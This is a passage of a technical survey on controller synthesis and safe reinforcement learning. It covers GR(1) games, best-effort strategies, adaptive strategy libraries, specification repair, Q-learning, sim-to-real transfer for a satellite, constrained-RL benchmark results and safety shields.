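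In their technical example, a client sends requests, and the controller has to grant each one at the next step. The assumptions are that requests keep coming and that the client never repeats a request before it receives a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the client has to wait forever after its first request, which violates the first assumption, so the controller wins. The usual rules for GR(1) games prevent this, because a controller loses if it violates a safety guarantee before the environment has violated a safety assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, no finite run violates it, and the controller can again win by withholding grants.

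*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* accepts only strategies that always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions, so the controller cannot win by forcing the environment to break them. Krishna and colleagues call such strategies *graceful*. The algorithm computes a more deeply nested fixpoint than the one used for ordinary games.

The second problem arises when something other than the controller makes an assumption fail. As in the tank's "paradise" state, the controller may then drop every guarantee. The flight-control system may stop serving planes altogether once a 101st arrives, and the robot may stop cleaning because one door has jammed. This can happen in practice, because a program that minimises the size of the controller's circuit can drop the guarantees to remove a few gates.

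Bloem and colleagues review several repairs. In *k-resilient* synthesis, the controller keeps its guarantees despite up to k violations of the safety assumptions, as long as it then has enough time without violations to recover. Other methods measure how badly the environment violates its assumptions and the controller its guarantees, and keep the controller's violations in proportion to the environment's. Most of these methods still design for the worst case, so a controller may do less than it could when the environment is not adversarial.

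### Doing one's best when no strategy wins

When a specification is unrealizable, a standard tool returns no strategy, but a *best-effort* strategy, also called an admissible one, always exists. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so a tool can look for a best-effort strategy from the start without giving up a guaranteed win.

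Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, prove that finding a best-effort strategy is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. Their algorithm solves two games on the same graph. The first treats the environment as an opponent and produces a winning region with a strategy for it. The second treats the environment as cooperating as far as the assumptions about it allow, and produces a strategy for the remaining states from which success is still possible. The controller plays the cooperative strategy until it reaches the winning region, then switches to the winning strategy. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes, the controller therefore secures the goal as soon as the environment's cooperation makes this possible.

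These methods are most practical for tasks that end, which designers can specify in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports that computing a best-effort strategy for such tasks, instead of returning no strategy, is feasible. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) extends the idea to tasks with several objectives. In its example, the environment's choice determines whether a robot can guarantee visits to rooms 2 and 3 or to rooms 4 and 5. The robot cannot guarantee either particular pair in advance, but it can always visit one of the pairs if its strategy responds to that choice.

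Best effort is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because the definition does not take into account which environments are likely. For example, a controller may be required to make a signal o true and see the environment answer with i at the next step, infinitely often. It cannot force this, since the environment may never answer. Setting o at every step is a best-effort strategy, but so is setting it at every hundredth step, because some environments answer only if o is set that rarely.

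A best-effort strategy can also be unsafe. If the charging robot's goal is the single formula "never collide, and eventually recharge", no strategy can guarantee it from the start. A best-effort strategy then only has to keep success possible, so the robot may drive at a person because it will succeed if they step aside. A designer should therefore solve the safety game first and look for a best-effort strategy only among the actions that keep the robot safe.

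Where a human operator is available, the controller can request help. Bloem and colleagues describe work by Li and others in which the controller compares the environment's behaviour with the counterstrategy, which is the environment's strategy for forcing a failure. As long as the two differ, the controller carries on. If they match, it alerts the operator a set number of steps before a failure could occur.

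### A worst-case bound with a good average

If probabilities are available but not fully trusted, a designer can use them to improve expected performance and leave them out of the worst-case guarantee. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues call this *beyond worst-case synthesis* in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (2013). The designer supplies a game, a probabilistic model of the environment's usual behaviour and two thresholds, μ and ν. The strategy must achieve a value above μ against every possible environment, and an expected value above ν under the probabilistic model. If the probabilities are wrong, the expected value may not exceed ν, but the worst-case guarantee still holds.

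*Expectations or Guarantees?* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a commuter who has the same 60-minute limit and three ways to travel as the traveller to Sydney. Of the plans that always meet the limit, the fastest on average is to try the train, then go home and cycle after three delays in a row. It averages about 37.6 minutes and takes at most 59. The car averages 33 minutes but can be late, and the bicycle averages 45. The plan needs memory because the commuter has to count the delays, whereas the best strategies for the worst case alone or the average alone need none.

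For such journeys, the algorithm adds the time already spent to each state. Like UPPAAL Stratego, it finds the safe choices before optimising among them. The graph grows with the numerical value of the limit, so measuring the hour in seconds instead of minutes can make the graph 60 times larger.

The same sequence of steps fails when the value is a long-run average, such as mean profit per step, because no finite graph is known to contain exactly the safe strategies. Bruyère and colleagues instead have the controller alternate between two strategies. It follows the strategy with the best expected value for K steps and adds up its gains. If the total is above the required level, it repeats this. Otherwise, it follows the best worst-case strategy for L steps, enough to make up the loss. As K grows, the chance of needing this recovery phase shrinks exponentially, while L has to grow only polynomially.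 In parts of the game where the worst-case bound is achievable, the controller can therefore get arbitrarily close to the best possible average.

A controller can therefore guarantee a long-run average with almost no loss in performance, but the guarantee still allows bad stretches of K steps. Such stretches are acceptable for energy use or profit. A later recovery phase cannot make up for a collision, so collision avoidance has to remain a separate safety property.

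### Opponents with limited memory

The person needs some memory to always block the robot, so another way to restrict the environment is to limit its memory. The designer assumes that the environment behaves like a machine with at most k internal states, which reads the robot's moves and responds with its own. This requires no probabilities and no knowledge of the person's aims. Kupferman, Lustig, Vardi and Yannakakis first studied synthesis under this assumption, and Raju and colleagues apply it to the charging robot.

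In the model, the person needs one state for each lane they block and one more to return to their starting place. With three states, they can block at most two of the three lanes, so the robot can find a free one by trying each. With four states, they can block all three, so the robot can never recharge.

A move that reveals how the environment behaves may also take the robot somewhere it cannot recover from, so a synthesis algorithm has to determine which experiments are safe. Raju and colleagues prove that the general problem is PSPACE-hard in k, which makes efficient algorithms very unlikely. They call a game *k-transducer live* if the controller can still succeed after any history that some k-state environment could have produced, which means that experiments in these games never do lasting harm. The charging example has this property for k = 3. Checking for the property is only co-NP-complete,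 and modern logic solvers can often handle such problems.

In such a game, the controller tries the possible environment machines one at a time, acting as if the current one were correct until the environment does something that contradicts it. This needs little memory but can take a long time. If each side has only two moves, there are 5,832 ways to write down a three-state machine and 1,048,576 ways to write down a four-state one, though many of them behave identically. Raju and colleagues leave faster adaptation to future work. The guarantee no longer holds if the person's habits change in a way that no k-state machine could reproduce.

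### Adapting to the assumptions that hold

Krishna and colleagues address both problems of GR(1) at once by seeking a controller that never sabotages the assumptions and still meets as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Known methods take doubly exponential time to compute one fixed strategy with both properties, so the researchers compute a collection of simpler strategies in advance and let the controller choose among them while it runs.

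The first component is the *strategy library*. For every subset of the assumptions, it contains a graceful strategy that meets as many guarantees as possible if only those assumptions hold. The vacuum robot's library has one strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, and each strategy visits every room the robot can reach through those doors. The program builds the library by trying sets of guarantees from largest to smallest and, for each of them, sets of assumptions from smallest to largest. It stores the first strategy it finds for each state and set of assumptions, because that strategy is the best one. With three assumptions and three guarantees, it has to solve 2⁶ = 64 games, and this number grows exponentially, but not doubly exponentially, as assumptions and guarantees are added.

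The controller next has to estimate which assumptions hold. No finite observation can settle whether a door will keep opening forever, so each *liveness monitor* produces a score w between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. It also stores a decay rate α. The rules are short:

- If the door is open at this step, set w to 1 and multiply α by a constant λ below 1.
- If it is closed, multiply w by 1 − α.

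The score of a door that stays shut falls towards 0. Each time the door is open, the decay slows, so the score of a door that keeps opening stays closer and closer to 1. Krishna and colleagues start with α = 0.5 and use λ = 0.9. If a door opens for one step in every five, its score drops to 0.09 between its first and second openings, but only to 0.46 after the tenth and 0.99 after the fiftieth.

The drawback is that the monitor is slowest to detect a failure in a door that has worked well. If the door jams after being open for 10 steps in total, its score halves about every 4 steps. If it jams after 50 open steps, the score takes about 270 steps to halve, and after 100 it takes about 52,000, which is more than 14 hours at one step a second.

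The third component turns the scores into a random choice. For each non-empty set B of assumptions, the controller computes

v = (lowest score in B) − max(highest score outside B, γ)

where γ = 1/ln(3 + t) is a correction that shrinks slowly with the number of steps t. The weight of B is (1 + v)/(1 − v), and its probability is its share of all the weights. A separate monitor, which records whether any assumption at all still holds, supplies the weight of the empty set. At every step, the controller draws a set at random and makes the move that the matching strategy prescribes. Suppose that after 100 steps the kitchen door has a score of 0.95, the bedroom door 0.10 and the extra monitor 0.95:

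| Doors assumed to keep opening | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 6.53 | 87.6% |
| Both | 0.79 | 10.6% |
| Bedroom only | 0.08 | 1.1% |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.7% |

The robot therefore mostly cleans what it can reach through the kitchen door but occasionally still tries the bedroom. Random choice has an advantage over a fixed timetable that tries each option in turn for longer and longer periods. With such a timetable, the robot would also meet the guarantees infinitely often, but increasingly rarely.

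The method relies on a definition of a *non-adversarial* environment with two conditions. First, the set of assumptions that keep recurring must be the same for every graceful controller strategy. Second, against any fixed strategy, each of these assumptions must recur within some time bound, which the controller does not need as an input. Doors on a timer satisfy both conditions. A door that closes whenever the robot is near fails the first, because it would never open for a robot that waits beside it but would open for one that stays away.

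For such environments, Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the random choice converges to the library strategy for the assumptions that hold. The proof has to account for feedback, because the robot's moves affect what the monitors observe and the monitors affect the robot's moves. The correction γ keeps every strategy's probability high enough that each one gets unbroken runs of any fixed length infinitely often, which gives time for the monitors to detect the recurring assumptions.

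The theorem is weaker than its wording might suggest, because it sets no deadline for convergence and allows early mistakes that the controller cannot undo. In one of the games that Krishna and colleagues analyse, the controller's first move takes it into one of two halves of the game, which it can never leave. If only the first assumption holds, the controller can achieve one guarantee in one half and none in the other. A controller that enters the wrong half at random can never achieve that guarantee, but it still satisfies the theorem.

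Every strategy in the library must also keep the run in the region where the controller can win the original specification against a fully adversarial environment. If doors can shut on the robot as it passes, that region is empty, and so is the library. The method can therefore improve a controller only if the specification is realizable. If it isn't, the designer still has to add an assumption, such as the one about open doors. Safety is easier to protect because the designer can delete unsafe moves from the graph before building the library, so the random choice never includes them.

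Krishna and colleagues tested a prototype, Grace, on 12 small games with 12 to 54 states and two or three assumptions and guarantees each. They compared it with a tool they built that uses earlier methods to compute a single fixed strategy. Grace was faster on 8 of the 12 games. On a lift controller with two assumptions and two guarantees, Grace took 6.3 seconds and the other tool took 2.4, but with three of each, Grace took 275 seconds and the other tool took 390. On the largest scheduling problem, Grace finished in 46 minutes, while the other tool had not finished after an hour. The method is far from industrial use, because 46 minutes is a long time for a graph of at most 54 states.

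They also measured how many steps the controller took to settle, meaning that the probability of the right strategy rose above 0.99 and stayed there. The averages ranged from 72 to 274 steps, which is faster than the published formulas allow. At step 274, γ is still about 0.18, which limits the weight of the right set to about 10, while at least one wrong set keeps a weight of about 0.7. The probability of the right strategy is therefore at most 0.94, and reaching 0.99 would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The prototype presumably uses a smaller correction, in which case the measurements do not show how fast the published algorithm converges.

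### Changing the specification after an assumption fails

An adaptive controller can handle only the missing assumptions that its designers anticipated. If the environment does something the specification rules out altogether, someone has to change the specification. Georgescu and colleagues automate this change and aim to weaken the guarantees as little as possible.

Their example is an arbiter that shares a communication bus between two clients. It must eventually grant every request, never serve both clients at once and never grant access while the bus is locked. These requirements could not all be met if the bus stayed locked forever, so the specification assumes □a, "the bus is always active". If the bus is locked at the first step, this assumption is false and the controller no longer has to meet any of its guarantees.

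An earlier repair method, by Buckworth and others, removes the assumption, along with the guarantee that forbids grants on a locked bus. The repaired specification is realizable, but the new controller ignores the lock. Georgescu and colleagues point out that a much smaller change is enough. If the assumption becomes □◇a ("the bus is active again and again"), the controller can hold each request until the bus is free and still meet all the original guarantees.

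They also mention a repair that allows a lock only while no client has access, but it deserves more suspicion. If the lock is set before the controller decides, the environment can keep the bus locked from the start without violating the new assumption. The controller can then win only by breaking the assumption itself, by granting access on a locked bus. A repair tool that checks only for realizability would accept this repair, so it needs to check for graceful strategies too.

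The full method uses a learning program to propose weaker formulas and a synthesis tool to test whether they are realizable. It then ranks several candidates by how much of the original specification they preserve and how well they would withstand further surprises. In five case studies, it found repairs that kept every original guarantee, and it consistently did better than deleting the violated assumptions and the guarantees that had become impossible to meet.

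Each repair generalises from very little evidence. A single locked step shows that □a is false, but not that the bus will ever become active again. If the lock is permanent, □◇a fails too, and no finite run can reveal this. For a safety-critical system, a deadline such as "the bus is never locked for more than ten steps in a row" is a better choice. This assumption is stronger and may be false, but the controller can detect the violation at the eleventh consecutive locked step and switch to a fallback.

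## Training a controller from samples

The controllers so far all depended on a model that somebody had to write. A reinforcement learner needs only the real machine or a simulator to train on, and a reward for each step. It improves by comparing the reward it predicted for an action with the reward it received.

### Q-learning, one step at a time

In *Q-learning*, a standard method for small problems, the learner keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward if the learner takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the learner observes the reward r and the next state s′, then updates one entry:

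Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is the new estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference added to the old estimate. The formula contains no transition probabilities. They affect the table only because common outcomes update it more often than rare ones.

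*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent to cross a six-by-six grid while an adversary tries to collide with it. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision, which also ends the *episode*, the run from one reset to the next. A table with one entry for each of the four directions in each of the 36 cells has 144 entries. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the entry for "right" in some cell is 40. The agent moves right, loses 1 point and arrives in a cell whose best entry is 60. The new estimate is −1 + 0.9 × 60 = 53, which is 13 above the old one, so the entry rises by 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 to 41.3.

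Now suppose the same move ends in a collision. No rewards follow, so the new estimate is −100, and the entry falls from 40 to 26. If the next-best direction has an entry of 20, the agent still prefers "right". It switches only after a second collision lowers the entry to 13.4. A higher learning rate would make the first collision count for more, but then one unlucky gust could also make the agent abandon a good route.

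A learner that always took the action with the highest entry might never find a better one, so it also has to explore. Under the *ε-greedy* rule, it picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest entry otherwise. Designers often start with a large ε and reduce it during training. With ε at 0.1 and four directions, the learner randomly picks any given direction on average once in 40 visits, even if that direction has led to a hundred collisions.

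Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rates shrink suitably. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a paper on learning with a backup policy, gives the usual condition on the rates, which is that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets this condition, but a constant rate of 0.1 does not, and with a constant rate random outcomes keep shifting the estimates.

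A table cannot list every state of a robot with a dozen joints that can each take any angle. *Policy-gradient* methods instead adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network whose weights determine the probability π(a | s) of each action. The program runs the policy and computes an *advantage* A for each action it took, which measures how much better the outcome was than the average from that state. It then shifts the weights in the direction A · ∇ log π(a | s), where ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase, so actions that did better than average become more likely. Because a large shift can ruin a working policy, the widely used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20 per cent, in one round.

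### What learning does well

A learner can exploit effects that nobody has modelled. For example, it can try different water levels and find out which ones save energy in the tank's heater. It can learn about safety in the same way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this the main advantage of methods without guarantees and recommends them where unsafe actions do little damage.

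Neural networks can also handle inputs far too large for an abstraction. In *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe learning, a simulated humanoid observes 376 numbers at each step and controls 17 joint torques. An abstraction that split each number into just two bands would have 2³⁷⁶ states, or about 10¹¹³. Camera images are harder to learn from. On five of the benchmark's eight tasks, none of the methods tested learned a useful policy from images, even when free to ignore safety.

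The third strength is average performance, as the unrestricted learner showed on the trip to Sydney.

### Can a learner be safe while it trains?

Many people who work on safe control doubt that reinforcement learning can ever be safe during training. Their argument has three premises:

- To converge, the learner must try every action in every state repeatedly.
- It does not know beforehand which actions are harmful.
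- A penalty changes its behaviour only after the harm has occurred.

If all three hold, a learner on a real machine has to cause accidents to learn to avoid them, like the agent that changed direction only after two collisions. A larger penalty would have prevented the second collision but not the first.

Penalties have other weaknesses. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the learner may exploit a detail the designer left out of the reward, or may act safely but neglect its task.

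The first premise is questionable because a controller can be good enough without being optimal. If a designer removes some actions, the learner converges to the best policy among those that remain. But the designer has to know which actions to remove, and a shield computes this from a model. The other replies to the argument are to try to make the accidents harmless or to give the learner some knowledge in advance.

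### Practising in a simulator

A simulator lets the learner have as many accidents as training requires. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used one to train a neural network to control InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that turns by changing the speed of three internal wheels. The network, trained with a variant of PPO, sets the torque on each wheel once a second. The first stage of training alone took 500 million steps, equivalent to almost 16 years in orbit. On 30 October 2025 the network turned the real satellite towards its target, and after 114 seconds it was holding all three axes within 1 degree.

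According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey, the learned controller met the 1-degree criterion in all seven trials, while the satellite's ordinary controller met it in three of seven. This is weak evidence that learning beats classical control. Djebko and colleagues' university had not tuned the ordinary controller for high performance, because the mission needed a pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees. The team also measured orientation with gyroscopes alone, so the figures exclude gyroscope error. Still, the flight shows that a policy can work in space without any training there. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar success with Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station.

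Training in a simulator leaves open the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated machine and the real one. The satellite InnoCube was far more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's magnetic field kept twisting it. Its wheels were unreliable at low speeds. After launch, the operators also limited how fast the satellite could rotate, a restriction that had not applied during the network's training. The team measured the magnetism in orbit, compensated for most of it and trained the network further under the new limits.

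*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the sources of differences between simulation and reality, and the remedies for them. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of gap because each needs its own remedy. In a *dynamics gap*, the real machine responds differently from the simulated one to the same command, which engineers can check by replaying identical commands on both. In a *distribution gap*, the machine meets objects or situations that training did not include. In an *objective gap*, the simulator counts something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part inserted to the right depth that would not hold in a real fixture. A control loop amplifies all of these gaps, because a small unexpected response takes the machine into a slightly unfamiliar state, where the policy's next action is a little worse, and the errors build up.

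The usual remedy for a dynamics gap is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's settings during training. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis and set the simulated sensor noise 20 per cent above the measured level. Training samples only some of the behaviours in such a range, whereas solving a game covers all of them, but neither method accounts for an effect left out of the model.

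The team therefore added safeguards beyond training. Software capped the wheels' speeds and torques, and each experiment could last at most 15 minutes. A monitor called the *Safety Cage* compared the satellite's measurements with fixed limits. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis, the monitor immediately switched the network off and put the satellite into an idle state. This works for a satellite, which can drift for a while without harm, but not for a car on a motorway. The cage also reacts only after a limit has been crossed, whereas a winning region excludes the earlier states from which crossing it is unavoidable.

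### Recorded data and safe starting policies

The second premise fails if the learner can study records of what others have done, such as logs from human drivers. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated robot on 2 million recorded steps, penalising it for moving away from recorded situations. The policy stayed within its safety limit and still performed reasonably well.

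Recorded data covers only what somebody has already tried. If pilots have never flown a drone between two buildings, their logs contain no collisions there, and a learner that extrapolates from them may rate the gap as a good shortcut. Penalising unfamiliar actions prevents this mistake but also rules out safe shortcuts, making the policy over-cautious. Collecting the data also involves risk.

A learner can instead begin with a policy that is safe but slow, and improve on it. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, keeps this starting policy as a fallback. Each unsafe event has a cost, and the total for an episode must stay within a budget d. Before each action a, the algorithm checks whether

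(cost so far) + γᵗ Q꜀(s, a) < d

where t is the number of steps taken and Q꜀ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking a and then following the starting policy. If the condition holds, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the starting policy takes over. The estimate adds a surcharge wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain, so the learner stays close to familiar behaviour at first and gains freedom as its data accumulate.

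Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe in the real environment, that the machine's behaviour is smooth to a known degree, that disturbances follow a normal distribution, and that the learned model's error margins contain the machine's true behaviour. In practice, they estimate those margins from the disagreement between several neural networks, and no theorem rules out all the networks making the same mistake.

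Wendl and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer past three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The starting policy came from a simulator. In five training runs, the car ended up earning about twice the starting policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. This is good evidence that learning on a real machine can be safe. The work leaves open how to obtain a safe starting policy. The algorithm's guarantee concerns expected cost, and Wendl and colleagues leave stricter constraints on particular states to future work.

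The original argument is therefore sound for a learner that starts on a real machine with no prior knowledge. A learner that has a simulator, records or a safe policy can avoid much of the harm, but its safety then depends on how well that prior knowledge matches the real machine.

### A limit on average cost

The budget in SOOPER comes from *constrained reinforcement learning*, which separates safety from reward. Each step has a reward r and a cost c, which is zero or positive, and the learner solves

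maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over all runs of the policy. The designer sets the limit d directly instead of guessing how large a penalty will discourage unsafe actions.

The most common method finds that penalty automatically. It trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ works like a price. After each round, the program compares the measured average cost C with the limit and changes the price:

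λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 35 and the step size η is 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.1. It keeps rising until the cost falls below 25, then decreases. Because the multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, the cost tends to overshoot and then oscillate. PID versions of the method, named after the classical controller, also respond to how fast the cost is changing, which dampens the oscillations.

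*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the limit at each update by searching policies close to the current one for the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. Both estimates come from a finite number of runs, so the true cost can still exceed the limit.

Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can have terrible runs. Suppose that d is 25 and that one policy has a cost of 25 in every run. Another has no cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of 2,500 in the remaining one, perhaps because of a crash. Both policies average 25, so they count as equally safe under the constraint. The limit still provides some protection because costs cannot be negative, so a policy that meets it can have a cost of 2,500 or more in at most one run in 100.

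Discounting weakens even this protection. With γ at 0.99, a cost at step 500 is multiplied by 0.0066. A crash with a cost of 2,500 at that step then adds about 16 to the total, so a policy that crashed at step 500 in every run would satisfy the constraint.

Setting d to zero would rule out costly runs, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. But a learner can only estimate the average, and a hundred runs without a crash do not show that crashes are impossible. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a 99 per cent chance that training keeps the *average* cost within the limit from 99 per cent of runs staying within it. In this field, a guarantee "with 99 per cent probability" often means only the first.

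### How often learners break the limit

Tomilin and colleagues compared plain PPO, which ignores costs, with seven methods for safe learning. The eight simulated tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, include steering around hazards, pushing a block and walking below a speed limit. They trained every method for 500 million steps and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. They counted a final policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25.

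| Method | How it treats cost | Safe at the end, out of 24 | Highest reward among safe policies, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the observation | 6 | 1 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| CRPO | Reduces it when over the limit, otherwise raises reward | 14 | 3 |
| P3O | Increases a penalty after violations | 17 | 8 |
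| PPOPID | Lagrange multiplier with damping | 19 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update | 20 | 6 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |

A fixed penalty, as in PPOCost, worked on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level but only two at the hardest. The plain Lagrangian method was the safest but rarely achieved the highest reward, so learning methods can be too cautious as well.

These results describe finished policies, but for four of the methods Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far the cost exceeded the limit during training at the easiest level. On the task in which a humanoid has to walk below a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself, which was 25. FOCOPS stayed within the limit but barely learned to walk, so its result there means little.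 On two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent "must first discover which behaviors are unsafe". On two other tasks, none of the four exceeded the limit during training, but even plain PPO ended within it there.

P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it exceeded the limit the most on seven. The damped Lagrangian method exceeded the limit less than the plain one on every task where either exceeded it. This difference is mostly not visible in their final scores.

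Published violation rates can leave out the most dangerous phase of training. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method with smaller cost swings, starts counting violations only after the first 30 per cent of the training budget. This is a fair way to compare how steady methods are later on, but Krasowski and colleagues note that learners of this kind are least safe at the start. Anyone who plans to train on a real machine needs violation rates counted from the first step.

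### Why "always" and "eventually" are hard to learn

Instead of a cost limit, a designer could give the learner an LTL formula to satisfy with the highest possible probability. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that for most formulas, no learner can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance. The exceptions are formulas that can be decided true or false within a known number of steps, such as "a holds now and at the next step".

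The proof uses two environments. In both, the learner starts in a state g and has two actions. One action leads to a goal h with a small probability p, the other leads to a trap q with the same probability, and otherwise the learner stays in g. The environments differ only in which action leads where. If the objective is "eventually reach h", always taking the action that can lead to h succeeds with probability 1, and always taking the other action fails with probability 1.

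Until the learner has left g at least once, it can only guess which environment it is in. The chance of leaving within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To be right with probability 1 − δ, it therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 95 per cent confidence, this is about 230 samples if p is 0.01, 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. As the learner does not know p, it can never tell whether it has seen enough.

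"Never reach q" is a safety property, but it fails for the same reason. A violation can take more steps to occur than there are in all of training. A deadline removes this difficulty. If p is one in a million and only the first 100 steps count, the learner leaves g with probability at most 0.0001, so even the wrong action is almost optimal.

Discounted rewards do not solve the problem, because they change the objective. If a learner receives 1 point for reaching the goal and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a cautious route that always arrives after 100 steps has an expected discounted reward of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A reckless route that arrives after one step half the time and crashes otherwise has one of about 0.50, so the learner takes it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) cites a proof that no translation into discounted rewards always preserves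 even near-optimal policies for reaching a goal. Many learning methods for LTL therefore have extra settings, such as discount factors, and match the formula only as these settings approach a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these methods as optimising a proxy, since no training run can reach that limit.

A guarantee after finitely many samples becomes possible again if the designer knows something about the environment, such as its smallest non-zero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues show what a learner can achieve without this knowledge. Their algorithm starts by guessing that the smallest probability is 1/2, then halves the guess at each stage and tightens its error margins at the same rate. If the true value is 0.001, the guess is low enough from the tenth stage onwards. With probability 1, the algorithm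 eventually produces only optimal policies. But the stage at which this happens depends on the unknown probabilities, so nobody can tell during training whether it has been reached.

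## Restricting a learner to provably safe actions

Solving a safety game gives a list of safe actions for every state in the winning region. A learner that chooses only from these lists cannot violate the specification in any environment that fits the model, even at the start of training.

### Learning inside a permissive strategy

Wen and colleagues set out the combination in four steps:

1. Compute a permissive strategy for the game.
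2. Delete every move of the controller that this strategy does not allow. Every run of the smaller game then satisfies the specification.
3. Let a learner look for the highest reward in the smaller game.
4. Translate the result back into a strategy for the original game.

They define a permissive strategy as a winning strategy that includes every winning strategy that works without memory. It is *maximally permissive* if it includes all winning strategies. For a safety property, the lists of safe actions form a maximally permissive strategy. Deleting the other actions therefore removes no winning strategy, so the best strategy in the smaller game is also the best winning strategy in the original game.

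Wen and colleagues define the best strategy as the one with the highest worst-case discounted reward across all possible environments. Their learner is a variant of Q-learning that uses the highest table entry in states where the controller moves and the lowest in states where the environment moves. The controller therefore accounts for the worst case in both reward and safety. A designer who cares more about average performance can use an ordinary learner in step 3, and the safety proof still holds.

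In the main example, two robots take turns on a square grid. The environment's robot must move to a neighbouring cell each turn, while the controlled robot may also stay where it is, and the two must never collide. The permissive strategy forbids the controlled robot from ending a turn in a cell next to the other robot. On a 10-by-10 grid, this excludes 360 of the 9,900 possible pairs of positions.

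The controlled robot earns 1 point whenever it ends its move diagonally next to the other robot, but it has to discover this by trial and error. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that ends every move in such a position earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. If it needs at least k steps to get there, it can earn at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which equal these upper limits for k from 0 to 3, so the learned strategy was optimal.

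The 3-by-3 grid took about 4 seconds to solve and learn. The 10-by-10 grid took 5 minutes to solve, then 13 minutes and 15.6 million steps to learn. The learner keeps a table that covers the whole game, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the method does not work with neural networks, which complex tasks need. Shields remove this restriction by separating the safety game from the learner's method of choosing actions.

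### Pre-shields

A shield needs only the safety requirement and an abstraction with the features that matter for it. The learner can use everything else too, including camera images. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *pre-shield* acts before the learner chooses:

1. The shield reads the latest observation.
2. It gives the learner a list of every action that stays in the winning region.
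3. The learner picks an action from the list.
4. The machine executes it, and the learner receives the reward and the next observation.
5. The shield uses the observation and the executed action to update its own state in the safety game.

In the water tank, for example, the list contains both valve settings when the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is free to switch. When the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the list contains only "closed".

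The learning algorithm has to accept such a list. When a neural network gives each action a probability, a program sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and scales up the rest. If the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO and deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, both have variants that do this.

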